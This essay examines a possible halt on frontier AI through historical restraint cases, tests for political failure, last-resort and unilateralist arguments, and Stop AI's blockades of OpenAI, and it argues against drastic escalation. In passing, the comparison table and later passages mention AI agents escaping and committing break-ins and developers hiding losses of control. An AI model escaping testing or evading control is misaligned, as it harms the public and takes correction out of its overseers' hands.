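Scientists sometimes act faster than governments. In 1973 researchers showed how to insert genes from one organism into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that put genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knew, their colleagues complied.

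About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The rules required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and still prohibited a few altogether. In June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter, the National Institutes of Health made similar rules binding on the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. Companies were soon using the technique to make human insulin.

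The pause worked partly because the researchers gave up little. The moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted seven months. No large industry depended on the technique yet, and most of the American researchers needed government grants. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies for a pause of similar length, but the leading developers did not pause.

The scientists' moratorium could not bind secret military laboratories, and a treaty banning biological weapons could not either. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and many others in signing a convention that banned developing or possessing them. The convention took effect in March 1975 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic techniques to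 design deadlier germs. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted only in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty. Iraq, which had also signed, built biological weapons in the 1980s.

Inspectors would have found it hard to tell a weapons laboratory from one that made vaccines. Research on AI algorithms raises the same difficulty.

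### How frontier AI compares

The cases differ in how visible the harm was, whether people had substitutes, how many producers a rule had to cover, how much armed forces wanted the technology, and how easily others could detect violations.

| Technology | Visible harm | Substitutes | Producers | Military value | Detecting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Loud booms, broken windows | Ordinary jets | One American project, two foreign rivals | Low | Easy |
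| Nuclear tests above ground | Fallout | Underground tests | Three signatories, plus France and China outside | High | Easy from a distance |
| CFCs | Ozone loss over Antarctica | Other gases, at a higher price | A limited number of chemical companies | Low | Possible from air samples |
| New nuclear weapons (the freeze) | Fear of war, but little direct harm | Existing weapons | Two superpowers | Very high | Easier for missiles than for warheads |
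| Recombinant DNA | None yet | Safer experiments | A small group of laboratories | Possible | Hard |
| Biological weapons | Little before 1979 | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Any state with good laboratories | Disputed | Very hard |
| Frontier AI | Break-ins by escaped agents, while catastrophe is a forecast | Existing models for current uses, nothing for greater abilities | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries | High | Easy for large data centres, hard for small ones and research |

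Frontier AI is most comparable to above-ground testing in its number of producers and in how easily it can be detected, at least while training needs enormous data centres. In military value, it has more in common with the freeze, and it may be the hardest case in the table for substitutes. The break-ins of 2026 put AI somewhere in the middle for visible harm.

It took about two years to get from the first public alarm to a binding rule for recombinant DNA, seven for the airliner, nine for nuclear tests and 13 for an international limit on CFCs. If we count from the March 2023 letter for AI, the same intervals end in 2025, 2030, 2032 and 2036. These dates are not forecasts, because there are only four cases and all of them ended in a rule. The list leaves out campaigns that gave up or are still waiting for one.

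The long waits ended in quick decisions. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report on Antarctic ozone, and the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. They had done much of the work beforehand. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, years of earlier talks had narrowed the disagreements, which helped negotiators finish so fast. A serious AI accident might likewise lead to a halt within a year or two if draft laws and inspection methods were ready. But the ozone layer can recover and nuclear tests can move underground, whereas the first unmistakable sign of an uncontrollable AI system might come too late to stop it.

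Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people suppose, and that they should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraining AI. The airliner, CFCs and the many abandoned nuclear programmes support his view. Recombinant DNA does too, if a short, conditional pause counts as restraint.

The opposing view is that restraint rarely holds when a technology has high military and commercial value. Governments gave up only the nuclear tests they could replace, never adopted the proposed nuclear freeze, and in some cases cheated on the biological weapons ban. Recombinant DNA research also fits this view, because scientists had resumed most of it before an industry developed around it. On present evidence, this view is the better guide to frontier AI, which both armed forces and companies want.

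The best counterexamples involve nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty kept a whole class of useful missiles out of American and Soviet arsenals for three decades, until it collapsed in 2019, and most states that considered building a bomb never built one. But the superpowers still had thousands of other warheads, and South Korea and Taiwan, which both abandoned bomb programmes under American pressure, relied on the United States for their security. States have found it easier to give up a powerful weapon when they kept something that served much the same purpose. An AI halt that let governments keep their existing models and narrow military systems would meet that condition only if governments didn't expect a rival's superintelligence to make both useless.

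## How to judge that political efforts have failed

The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze in 1982 and passed one nine months later, but the arms race continued. Observers would have been wrong to conclude from the first vote that the House would never back a freeze, or from the second that the arms race would end. Supporters of an AI halt have the same trouble judging their own results. A mistake could be more serious for them, because the claim that politics has failed is often the first step in an argument for drastic options.

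### Five outcomes that people call failure

People say politics has failed when nobody has seriously tried a measure, when legislators delay or defeat it, when they pass a law that is too weak, or when developers evade a law that is strong enough. Each of these five outcomes has a sign that outsiders can observe and a remedy within ordinary politics.

| Outcome | Observable sign | Ordinary remedy |
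|---|---|---|
| Never seriously tried | There is no bill, or nobody has asked for a hearing or a vote on it | Introduce one and campaign for it |
| Delayed | Supporters ask for a vote and leaders set no date | Put pressure on the leaders or replace them |
| Defeated | The measure loses a vote on its merits, or a veto stands | Persuade opponents or unseat them |
| Passed but too weak | Developers legally train ever larger models | Amend the law |
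| Passed but evaded | Developers train larger models illegally | Inspect and prosecute |

The serious effort to ban superintelligence in American politics is only three months old, and hardly anyone tried before the autumn of 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent politician in the country to propose an outright ban, which he did on 3 September. He and Casar introduced their bill 20 days later. According to Crowell & Moring, Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly also plans to propose prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

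"Delayed" best describes the position in December 2026. In mid-September, senators had proposals from Sanders, Hawley and the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, but no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Kennedy thought an AI bill could not pass before the midterms, and probably not in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the speaker to postpone the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

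A leader who never schedules a vote spares colleagues from taking a position, so delay can hide a refusal. Until January, legislators can blame the delay on the election, the short session after it and the fact that every pending bill is about to lapse. If no committee of the new Congress has held a hearing on any kind of pause by the end of 2027, those reasons will no longer explain the delay.

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on a halt, so Congress has not defeated one. The nearest thing to a defeat came on 16 September, when Kennedy tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would make developers build a shutdown switch into advanced models. This procedure needs the consent of every senator, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He thought the requirement was so open-ended that it might cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill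 switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection does not show how the other senators would have voted, and requiring a shutdown switch is a much weaker measure than a halt.

Whether a law is too weak depends on what its supporters wanted. If Congress passed the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose but left out their pause, ControlAI would have most of what it asked for and Irreplaceable would not. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election. In late November, Obernolte still hoped that the House would pass his AI bill before Democrats took over, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give a standards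 centre in the Commerce Department $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry. The centre could teach legislators a good deal about frontier models, but it would not stop anyone from training them.

Supporters of a halt could avoid much of the argument over whether a law has failed by agreeing on a numerical test beforehand. If companies start as many training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the year after the law takes effect as in the year before, the law has not halted frontier development. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the law is too weak to prohibit those runs or developers are breaking it.

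There is no halt to evade yet, but American controls on chip exports show the difference between using a gap in the rules and evading them. Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in data centres abroad were using a gap, which the Commerce Department addressed in November. Smuggling chips would be evasion. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only in November 2026, although it says it followed proper procedure. People can fairly call this slow enforcement, but the remedy is to enforce the rules better.

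### Political and technical time

Whether a delay is harmless or fatal depends on how much time there is. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal, published 19 months before ChatGPT's release, had no specific rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. A company can train a new frontier model in a few months, so developers produced several generations of models while Europe was making the law.

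That comparison exaggerates how slow politics has to be. The Act came into force in August 2024, and lawmakers gave companies and regulators the next two years to prepare. A pause could start the day it became law, as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would. The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours. Legislation usually takes years because people who can block it disagree, but they can act much faster after a shock changes their minds.

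How much time is left depends on the forecast. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame reported in September 2026, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

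| | By mid-2028 | By the start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| New Congresses that will have sat | One, for 18 months | Twelve, eleven of them for a full term |
| Congressional elections from now on | None | 11 |
| Presidential elections from now on | None | 6 |
| Chance of a halt if each full Congress has a 10% chance of imposing one | Under 10% | 69% |

The 10 per cent chance that each Congress acts is invented. The final figure, 1 − 0.9<sup>11</sup>, is the chance that at least one of eleven Congresses acts. It is too high if the same obstacle stops all of them, such as an industry that grows richer every year or a rival country that refuses to cooperate. It also does not account for how much harder a halt becomes to enforce as algorithms improve.

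The verdict depends heavily on when someone expects the decisive moment. In December 2026, a person who expects it in mid-2028 has one Congress left, with Trump in office throughout, and could reasonably think that the political route is nearly closed. Someone who expects it in 2050 has twelve Congresses ahead and would find it absurd to give up so early.

Neither date is a deadline. The two milestones are so different that both forecasts could be right. AI could automate long research projects in 2028 and surpass professionals in every desk job two decades later. A cautious person would also want a halt well before a median date, because there is a 50% chance that the milestone arrives earlier. Governments also need time to put a law into effect. If passing one took all of 2027 and building a working inspectorate took all of 2028, inspections would start six months after the earlier date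 and 21 years before the later one.

### What "last resort" requires

Under the last-resort condition, people must try less harmful means, or reasonably judge them useless, before using a more harmful one. The best-known version for civil disobedience comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, in a text reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. Rawls assumes a nearly just democracy in which a minority suffers a serious injustice. Before disobeying the law, the minority should normally have appealed to the majority in good faith and failed. Signs of failure include political parties indifferent to its claims, legislators who ignore its attempts to repeal a law, and unsuccessful legal protests.

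For Rawls, people have done enough by legal means when "past actions have shown the majority immovable or apathetic", so that further attempts seem fruitless. They need not exhaust every legal means, because they can always repeat an appeal. Even the requirement to try legal means first is only a presumption. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, Rawls would not expect the minority to go through normal politics first.

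By this standard, the case that AI politics has failed is weak as of December 2026. Nearly two-thirds of Americans say that AI is developing too fast, and voters have just replaced the majority in both houses. Members of both parties are drafting AI bills. The public is neither immovable nor apathetic, though it has not clearly asked for a halt.

A supporter of a halt could answer that persuading more voters might change nothing for years, because the president can veto a bill that most legislators want and 41 senators can block it. That is a fair complaint about the American system, but it would be stronger if both chambers had passed a halt and the president had vetoed it. At present nobody knows whether a majority in either chamber would vote for a halt.

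The ethics of war has a similar condition, called last resort, and philosophers have debated its meaning in more detail. Michael Walzer, who wrote much of the modern theory, objects that no war could be justified if the condition were taken literally, because "there is always something else to do" (quoted by Aloyo in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*). A government can hold another round of talks or give sanctions another month. Campaigners can likewise always reintroduce a bill or wait for the next election. Every outcome in the table of failures has a remedy of this kind, so a literal condition could never be met in politics either.

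Aloyo distinguishes four versions of the last-resort requirement. The first and strictest requires people to try every peaceful option, and fails for the reason Walzer gives. The second allows force only when it is necessary, so any chance of peaceful success, however small, rules force out. The third requires people to try only the peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of working, and for a reasonable time. The fourth also requires them to compare the harm each option would do, since some sanctions kill more people than a short war.

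The third version answers Walzer, because people need not have tried everything if they can reasonably judge that the remaining options are useless. But people can't say what "a reasonable time" is unless they know roughly how much time they have, and nobody can tell when AI will pass the point of no return. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a halt becomes impossible. Waiting two years for the new Congress to finish its work then carries a 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> chance, or about 10 per cent, of losing the option. If the yearly chance is 40 per cent, the risk over the same two years is 64 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two cases.

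With so little evidence, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. The philosopher John Lango, whom Aloyo quotes, places it on whoever wants to use force. They must show with "clear and convincing evidence" that each detailed peaceful plan would fail, be disproportionate or be substantially more awful. Nobody could show that about AI politics today. Aloyo would abandon the last-resort condition, because waiting can also kill people. In his example, a state tries sanctions first and they fail, while the enemy uses the time to arm itself for a much bloodier war.

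People who think AI threatens everyone will recognise the fear in this example. But the state in Aloyo's example knows that an early war would have had a better chance of success than sanctions. He also keeps two requirements that are hard to meet in the case of AI. An act must have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim, and it must be the policy likely to do the fewest severe harms to innocent people.

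Not knowing the deadline is also a better reason to increase lawful efforts than to break the law. Campaigners can press for hearings, chip registers and a treaty all at once, without waiting for one to fail before trying the next. To guard against their own impatience, they can write down in advance which events would convince them that a route had closed. These might be a lost floor vote in the new Congress, then a veto that stands, then a president elected in 2028 who also refuses. The list would not reveal the deadline, but it would stop campaigners from treating every setback as proof that political efforts had failed.

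### Comparing the chances

People considering escalation have to estimate how much it would change the chance of a halt, and weigh that change against the harm they would cause.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary politics has a 10 per cent chance of producing a halt, and that some campaigners are considering blockading data centres. The disruption itself would raise that chance by 1 percentage point, perhaps because an investor loses patience, but it would also annoy voters and embarrass friendly legislators, which would lower it by 3.

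| | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| Politics alone | 10% |
| Direct effect of the blockade | +1 point |
| Lost political support | −3 points |
| Politics with the blockade | 8% |

The blockade lowers the chance of a halt from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, so it fails the test even without counting the harm to the people it delays. Campaigners who reason that they have nothing to lose, because politics alone will probably fail, overlook the 10 per cent chance that it will succeed.

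The answer depends heavily on how much support the blockade would lose. If it lost half a point, it would raise the chance of a halt to 10.5 per cent. If it gained 3 points instead of losing them, the chance would be 14 per cent. Organisers therefore need evidence about how the public reacts to disruption, and should distrust their own estimates, since the people most eager for a blockade will tend to expect the friendliest reaction.

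A positive difference still has to be large enough to justify the harm. A peaceful blockade that makes some office workers late needs only a small benefit, while sabotage that might injure a technician would need a much larger one. A halt would also not guarantee safety. If it would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10, then raising the chance of a halt by half a percentage point lowers that risk by only 0.05 percentage points.

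### When the loss is everyone

This kind of weighing fails when the loss is human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, so an attack that did this by killing 100 people would seem justified 80 times over. If extinction would also prevent 10 trillion future lives, a reduction of one in a billion saves 10,000 of those on average. With stakes this large, almost any act would seem justified as long as the person planning it can imagine some tiny benefit.

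But nobody can estimate such benefits. In the blockade example, changing one guess by a few points turned a gain into a loss. No evidence supports an estimate of one in a million, and the attack could just as easily increase the risk. It might discredit the campaign for a halt or drive AI development into secret military laboratories, and any added risk would also be multiplied by 8 billion.

Opponents of a halt can use the same kind of calculation. Someone who believes that superintelligence would protect humanity from engineered pandemics could conclude that a successful campaign for a halt would put everyone's life at risk, and that almost anything is permissible to stop it. Neither side could check the other's calculation.

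Many people take this as a reason to keep firm moral limits, such as a rule against killing or injuring bystanders, that no personal estimate can override. They can hold this view and still believe that extinction would be the worst possible loss. One argument for such limits is that if people could kill whenever they predicted it would be worthwhile, every group with a theory about the end of the world could do so too, and most of those theories have been wrong.

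An absolute rule against violence would forbid a violent act even if someone knew for certain that it would save everyone. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, and some therefore allow exceptions when the stakes are enormous. But an exception that also required certainty about the danger and the remedy would not apply to AI, because people disagree about whether there is a danger at all and nobody knows what a drastic act would achieve.

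### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning people make mistakes, and one person's mistake may be enough for a harmful act to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best and can each do something that affects everybody. Each member has to estimate whether the act would do more good than harm. If it would be harmful, most members will see this and hold back, but the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody overestimates the benefit and goes ahead.

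If *N* people judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 100 people and a 1 per cent chance each, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 per cent. With 1,000 people it is over 99.99 per cent. To keep the chance below 5 per cent in a group of 100, each person would have to be wrong less than about once in 2,000 times.

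Members of a real movement don't judge independently, because they read the same forecasts and talk to one another. This makes it less likely that one of them errs alone but more likely that many err together. Even so, the calculation explains why a movement can be almost entirely peaceful and sensible and still contain someone who does serious damage in its name.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the problem. First, people can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, they can correct for their own likely error by asking why everyone else has held back. In the model, a person in a group of four should act only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error. Third, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", they can keep their own opinion and leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote.

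The best objection is that people acting alone have often brought about what others later recognised as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, but respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the wider public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if officials would not. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes their concession its main argument.

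Ellsberg also gave the public information and left it to decide what to do about the war, which drastic action against AI usually doesn't do. An AI company employee who reveals hidden losses of control leaves the public the same choice, whereas a saboteur makes the decision for everyone else.

The curse also applies to AI developers. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk would decide for everyone, even if the other nine held back. This is a strong argument for binding all developers by law, but supporters of a halt can hardly use it while claiming the right to make an equally large decision by themselves. Bostrom and colleagues also include cases in which any one member of a group can block something useful. For example, a treaty that needs every government's signature fails if a single government misjudges it and refuses to sign.

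### Who may make the judgement

Rawls thinks that individuals have to decide for themselves whether civil disobedience is justified, because nobody can hand over responsibility for their own acts. But he thinks they must base the decision on the principles behind the constitution, which other citizens share, rather than on their own preferences. They must also be open to the charge that they applied those principles wrongly. He compares them to scientists, who have no final authority above them but still mostly agree because they judge evidence by common standards.

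Relying on one person's judgement that political efforts have failed works best when that person also bears the consequences. An engineer who concludes that politics has failed and resigns from an AI company mainly risks a salary. If the same engineer damaged a data centre that hospitals rely on, patients who had no part in the decision would bear the risk. The more an act harms other people, and the harder it is to undo, the less one person's judgement can be enough to justify it.

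A movement can correct some individual errors by debating a plan and voting on it. But everyone in a movement for a halt already thinks the danger is serious, so even a unanimous vote may only repeat a shared mistake. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar doubt about limiting votes to people able to act when the decision would affect millions of others.

Rawls adds that if one minority is entitled to disobey the law, so is every other minority with an equally good case, and that if they all did so at once they might damage the constitution that protects them. He wants such groups to coordinate, and he warns that an injured minority is tempted to overrate its claims. Opponents of abortion believe that lives are at stake, and they have campaigned for decades and lost many votes. If three months without a vote on a bill were enough to show that politics had failed, they and many others could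 have claimed long ago that it had.

Courts are better placed to be impartial, since they hear both sides and give reasons. But they normally act after the event and rule only on the case in front of them. A judge considering a necessity defence may have to decide whether the defendants had lawful alternatives, a narrower question than whether democracy can control AI.

An elected body has the strongest claim to decide for everyone, and it can act on its conclusion. Congress could find that voluntary commitments had failed and replace them with law, and a state could do the same if Congress did nothing. But a legislature accused of failing would be judging its own case. One way to avoid this is to settle the criteria early. When Rand Paul blocked the shutdown-switch bill, he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy rejected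 the proposal as another delay (A News). Such a committee could recommend measurable triggers, such as a set number of escapes from testing in a year, that would require both chambers to vote on a pause within weeks. Congress could still vote no or repeal the rule, but it could not avoid the question by doing nothing.

For Rawls, the final court of appeal is the electorate as a whole, not the legislature or the judges. On AI, this electorate is incomplete because people in other countries would share the danger but have no vote. It is also slow. Americans next elect a Congress and a president in November 2028, which is too late for anyone who believes the mid-2028 forecast. Such a person would still have 18 months to persuade the newly elected officials.

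## Civil disobedience against AI companies

Some campaigners are not waiting for Congress to act. Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI smarter than humans. Its members blocked OpenAI's doors several times in 2024 and 2025, and one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for it in August 2026.

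### The blockades of OpenAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. By the group's own account, they blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September that year and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. They expected to be arrested and planned to tell a court that they had acted to prevent a greater harm.

While those charges were pending, they went back. On Saturday 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, a press release from the San Francisco District Attorney, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization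 protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED, so the blockade can't have stopped much work.

Kirchner argued that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. Few technologies could pass such a test, and the argument supports a permanent ban much better than a pause. Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, told reporters in November 2025 that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what they would do if they believed that.

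### What makes disobedience civil

For Rawls, lawbreaking counts as civil disobedience only if it is public, non-violent and conscientious. By giving fair notice, harming nobody and accepting the legal consequences, protesters show the majority that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. They may break a law they do not oppose, such as trespass law, if breaking the one they oppose is impossible or pointless. Protesters against AI companies would struggle to meet Rawls's further condition that civil disobedience be a last resort.

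The February blockade fits this definition well. Stop AI had announced that at least six people would risk arrest, and the protesters waited for the police. Before her trial, Kaufmyn said she was "willing to accept the consequences", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. She pleaded not guilty, but protesters can defend themselves and still answer to the courts, as Rawls asks. Reichstadter is a harder case because he returned to OpenAI in December 2025 despite a judge's order to stay away, and police arrested him again. He acted openly, announcing his plan on X the day before, but someone who keeps defying a court gives the public less reason to believe he respects the law.

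The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is too narrow. On her account, it means breaking the law out of sincere conviction, in order to communicate that conviction to someone who can act on it. The audience can be a company as well as the public. Protesters need not seek punishment or give notice, since notice would let the police prevent the protest. Limited violence does not automatically make an act uncivil. But communicating requires treating the audience as capable of listening, so her account does not easily cover acts that mainly force the other side to give in.

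Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She accepts that secret, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive acts are uncivil, but argues that some are justified, even in a fairly democratic country. People who shelter migrants from deportation, for instance, have to act secretly to succeed. One of her arguments starts from the ordinary duty to rescue someone in serious danger when the burden on the rescuer is modest. If that duty can outweigh a law, the rescuer doesn't owe the authorities a public explanation. She still expects people who disobey to respect others' basic interests, including their lives and bodily safety, and to choose the least harmful means that would work.

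The three accounts treat different blockades differently.

| Blockade | Rawls | Brownlee | Delmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters announce a sit-in, chain the door and wait for the police | Civil | Civil | Civil |
| They chain the door secretly at night and explain themselves later | Not civil | Can be civil | Uncivil, but possibly justified |
| They block every entrance daily until the company can't work | Not civil if they mean to compel | Doubtful, because force replaces persuasion | Possibly justified if it prevents a grave wrong at little harm to others |

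Delmas's argument from rescue applies less well to protesters who chain an AI company's doors, even if they believe that everyone is in danger, than to a family that hides a migrant. The family protects that person the same night, whereas chaining the doors protects people from superintelligence only if a government or company later decides to stop. The argument works better for an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal that a dangerous model has escaped, since the warning could help people directly.

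### Is imposing a risk an injustice?

Civil disobedience can be unjustified even when it is civil. Rawls reserves it mainly for clear and substantial injustices, above all violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote. He excludes most disputes about economic policy because citizens can reasonably disagree about whether an injustice has occurred.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, thinks AI companies are doing something plainly wrong. "These companies have put a gun to all of our heads," he said. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. Rawls counts freedom from physical assault among the basic liberties, and nobody asked the public to consent to this risk.

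Ordinary safety regulation gives this argument some support. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most an industry may impose on members of the public. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit. Amodei's one-in-four estimate of a very bad outcome is much higher, though it also covers outcomes short of extinction.

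However, engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant using records of past leaks and failures. The figure for AI has no such records behind it, and many informed people put it close to zero. Drivers also impose small risks on strangers, and nobody considers that unjust if the risk is reasonable. Whether AI development is more like Russian roulette or driving depends on the size of the risk, which is what people dispute. An imposed risk can be an injustice in Rawls's sense, but this one isn't yet clear enough to meet his standard. That could change if a developer's own tests showed that it could not control a model and the developer kept training a stronger one, because citizens could then see the wrong without accepting a contested theory.

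### Appealing to a majority or overriding it

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a similar problem in the 1980s, when Germans were blocking bases meant for American nuclear missiles. He distinguished disobedience against an unjust policy from disobedience against one that is merely foolish or dangerous. Black Americans who sat at segregated lunch counters were opposing a majority that treated them as inferior, whereas most missile protesters thought the majority had misjudged its own safety. Dworkin found it much harder to justify forcing the majority to give way in the second case, because majority rule exists to settle disagreements about the common interest.

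Opposition to AI development is mostly of this kind, since a catastrophe would also kill the people who support development. Stop AI could reply that the decision is also unjust to people who have no vote on it, such as children and foreigners. Their lack of a vote is a good reason to speak up for them, but it does not show that they would choose a ban.

A protest can appeal to the public or try to override it, and the two can look the same to a bystander. It is an attempt to override if the plan could succeed while the public remained unconvinced. The February blockade was an appeal in practice, because a chain on a closed office could only attract attention. But before the October 2024 blockade, Stop AI claimed that a small group could stop AGI development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. If that worked, a few dozen people would have decided a question on which hundreds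 of millions are entitled to a say.

Organisers respond by pointing to the 2023 poll in which most Americans wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. They conclude that OpenAI and the government are the ones ignoring the majority. But people who agree with a statement in a survey have not authorised anyone to enforce it.

Protesters can use pressure to force a negotiation rather than to override a democratic decision. Martin Luther King wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that direct action was meant to create enough tension that a city which had long refused to negotiate would have to. Sit-ins and boycotts cost shopkeepers money, and his campaign also broke a court order against marching. A blockade that stops work at an AI company for a morning to get a public hearing is closer to King's approach than one that continues until the company closes. King's supporters had a stronger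 claim to use such pressure than AI protesters do, because Alabama kept most Black citizens from voting.

### The necessity defence

In a criminal court, the necessity defence excuses people who broke the law because it was the only way to avert a greater and imminent harm. This is a narrower test than whether their cause was just. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard.

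In California, defendants who plead necessity must prove that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. They must also prove that they believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person in their position would have believed the same. Federal courts also require that the defendant reasonably expected the act to avert the harm. A judge can keep the defence from the jury if the evidence for any one element is too weak.

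Stop AI has difficulty showing imminence because the danger it warns of is one to three years away. The group could argue that the decisive moment comes well before the deaths, when a developer trains a system nobody can later stop, but it can't say when that will happen. Speaking to Democracy Now! from jail, Kaufmyn also named harms she believes AI is already causing, including surveillance, job losses and suicides. Those are easier to call imminent, but chaining a door for an hour does nothing to prevent them.

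Defendants have an even harder time proving that they had no legal alternative when police have just offered them one a few feet away. The protesters could also have petitioned legislators or campaigned for a ban. They might reply that such methods work too slowly, but courts usually ask whether a lawful option was reasonably available, not whether it was likely to succeed.

Because the office was closed, it is hard to claim that the blockade would have averted anything. Even on a weekday, OpenAI's staff could have worked from home, and other companies would have continued their work. Proportion is the easiest element for Stop AI to satisfy, since delaying an employee is a trivial harm compared with human extinction. But Stop AI must also satisfy the other elements, so the size of the feared harm can't decide the case by itself.

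The leading federal case on the necessity defence is *United States v. Schoon*, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals decided in 1991. About 30 people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed imitation blood on the counters and demanded an end to American funding for El Salvador's government. The court distinguished direct disobedience, which means breaking the law one opposes or blocking its use in a particular case, from indirect disobedience, which means breaking some other law in protest. It ruled that the necessity defence is never available for indirect disobedience against government policy.

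The judges' reasons match the elements. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted does not count as a legal harm simply because someone opposes it. Occupying a tax office could not end the funding without a further decision by Congress. People can always petition Congress, however unlikely they are to succeed. These reasons reflect a concern for democracy, since a jury of twelve would otherwise be reviewing foreign policy.

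Krueger has suggested that people may come to see Kaufmyn as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. Under the distinction drawn in *Schoon*, the two acts differ because Parks broke the segregation rule she opposed, while Kaufmyn broke property laws that she would presumably keep. *Schoon* did not bind the judge in Kaufmyn's case, because the case was in a state court and Kaufmyn was protesting against a company. But California courts have also refused the necessity defence to people who blocked abortion clinics, partly because a legal activity could not count as the harm. That reasoning could also apply to training a frontier model, which is legal.

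State courts have been more willing to hear the necessity defence from climate protesters. In 2016 a Washington state judge let five people who had blocked an oil train present evidence of necessity, but then refused to let the jury consider the defence. The jury convicted them of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing the train. In 2019 a Washington appeals court overturned a pipeline protester's burglary conviction because the trial judge had barred the defence. In 2021 the state's supreme court let a pastor who had blocked trains argue necessity because he had evidence that years of lawful efforts had failed. Stop AI would need to show something close to this, but it was founded in 2024 and had no such record by February 2025.

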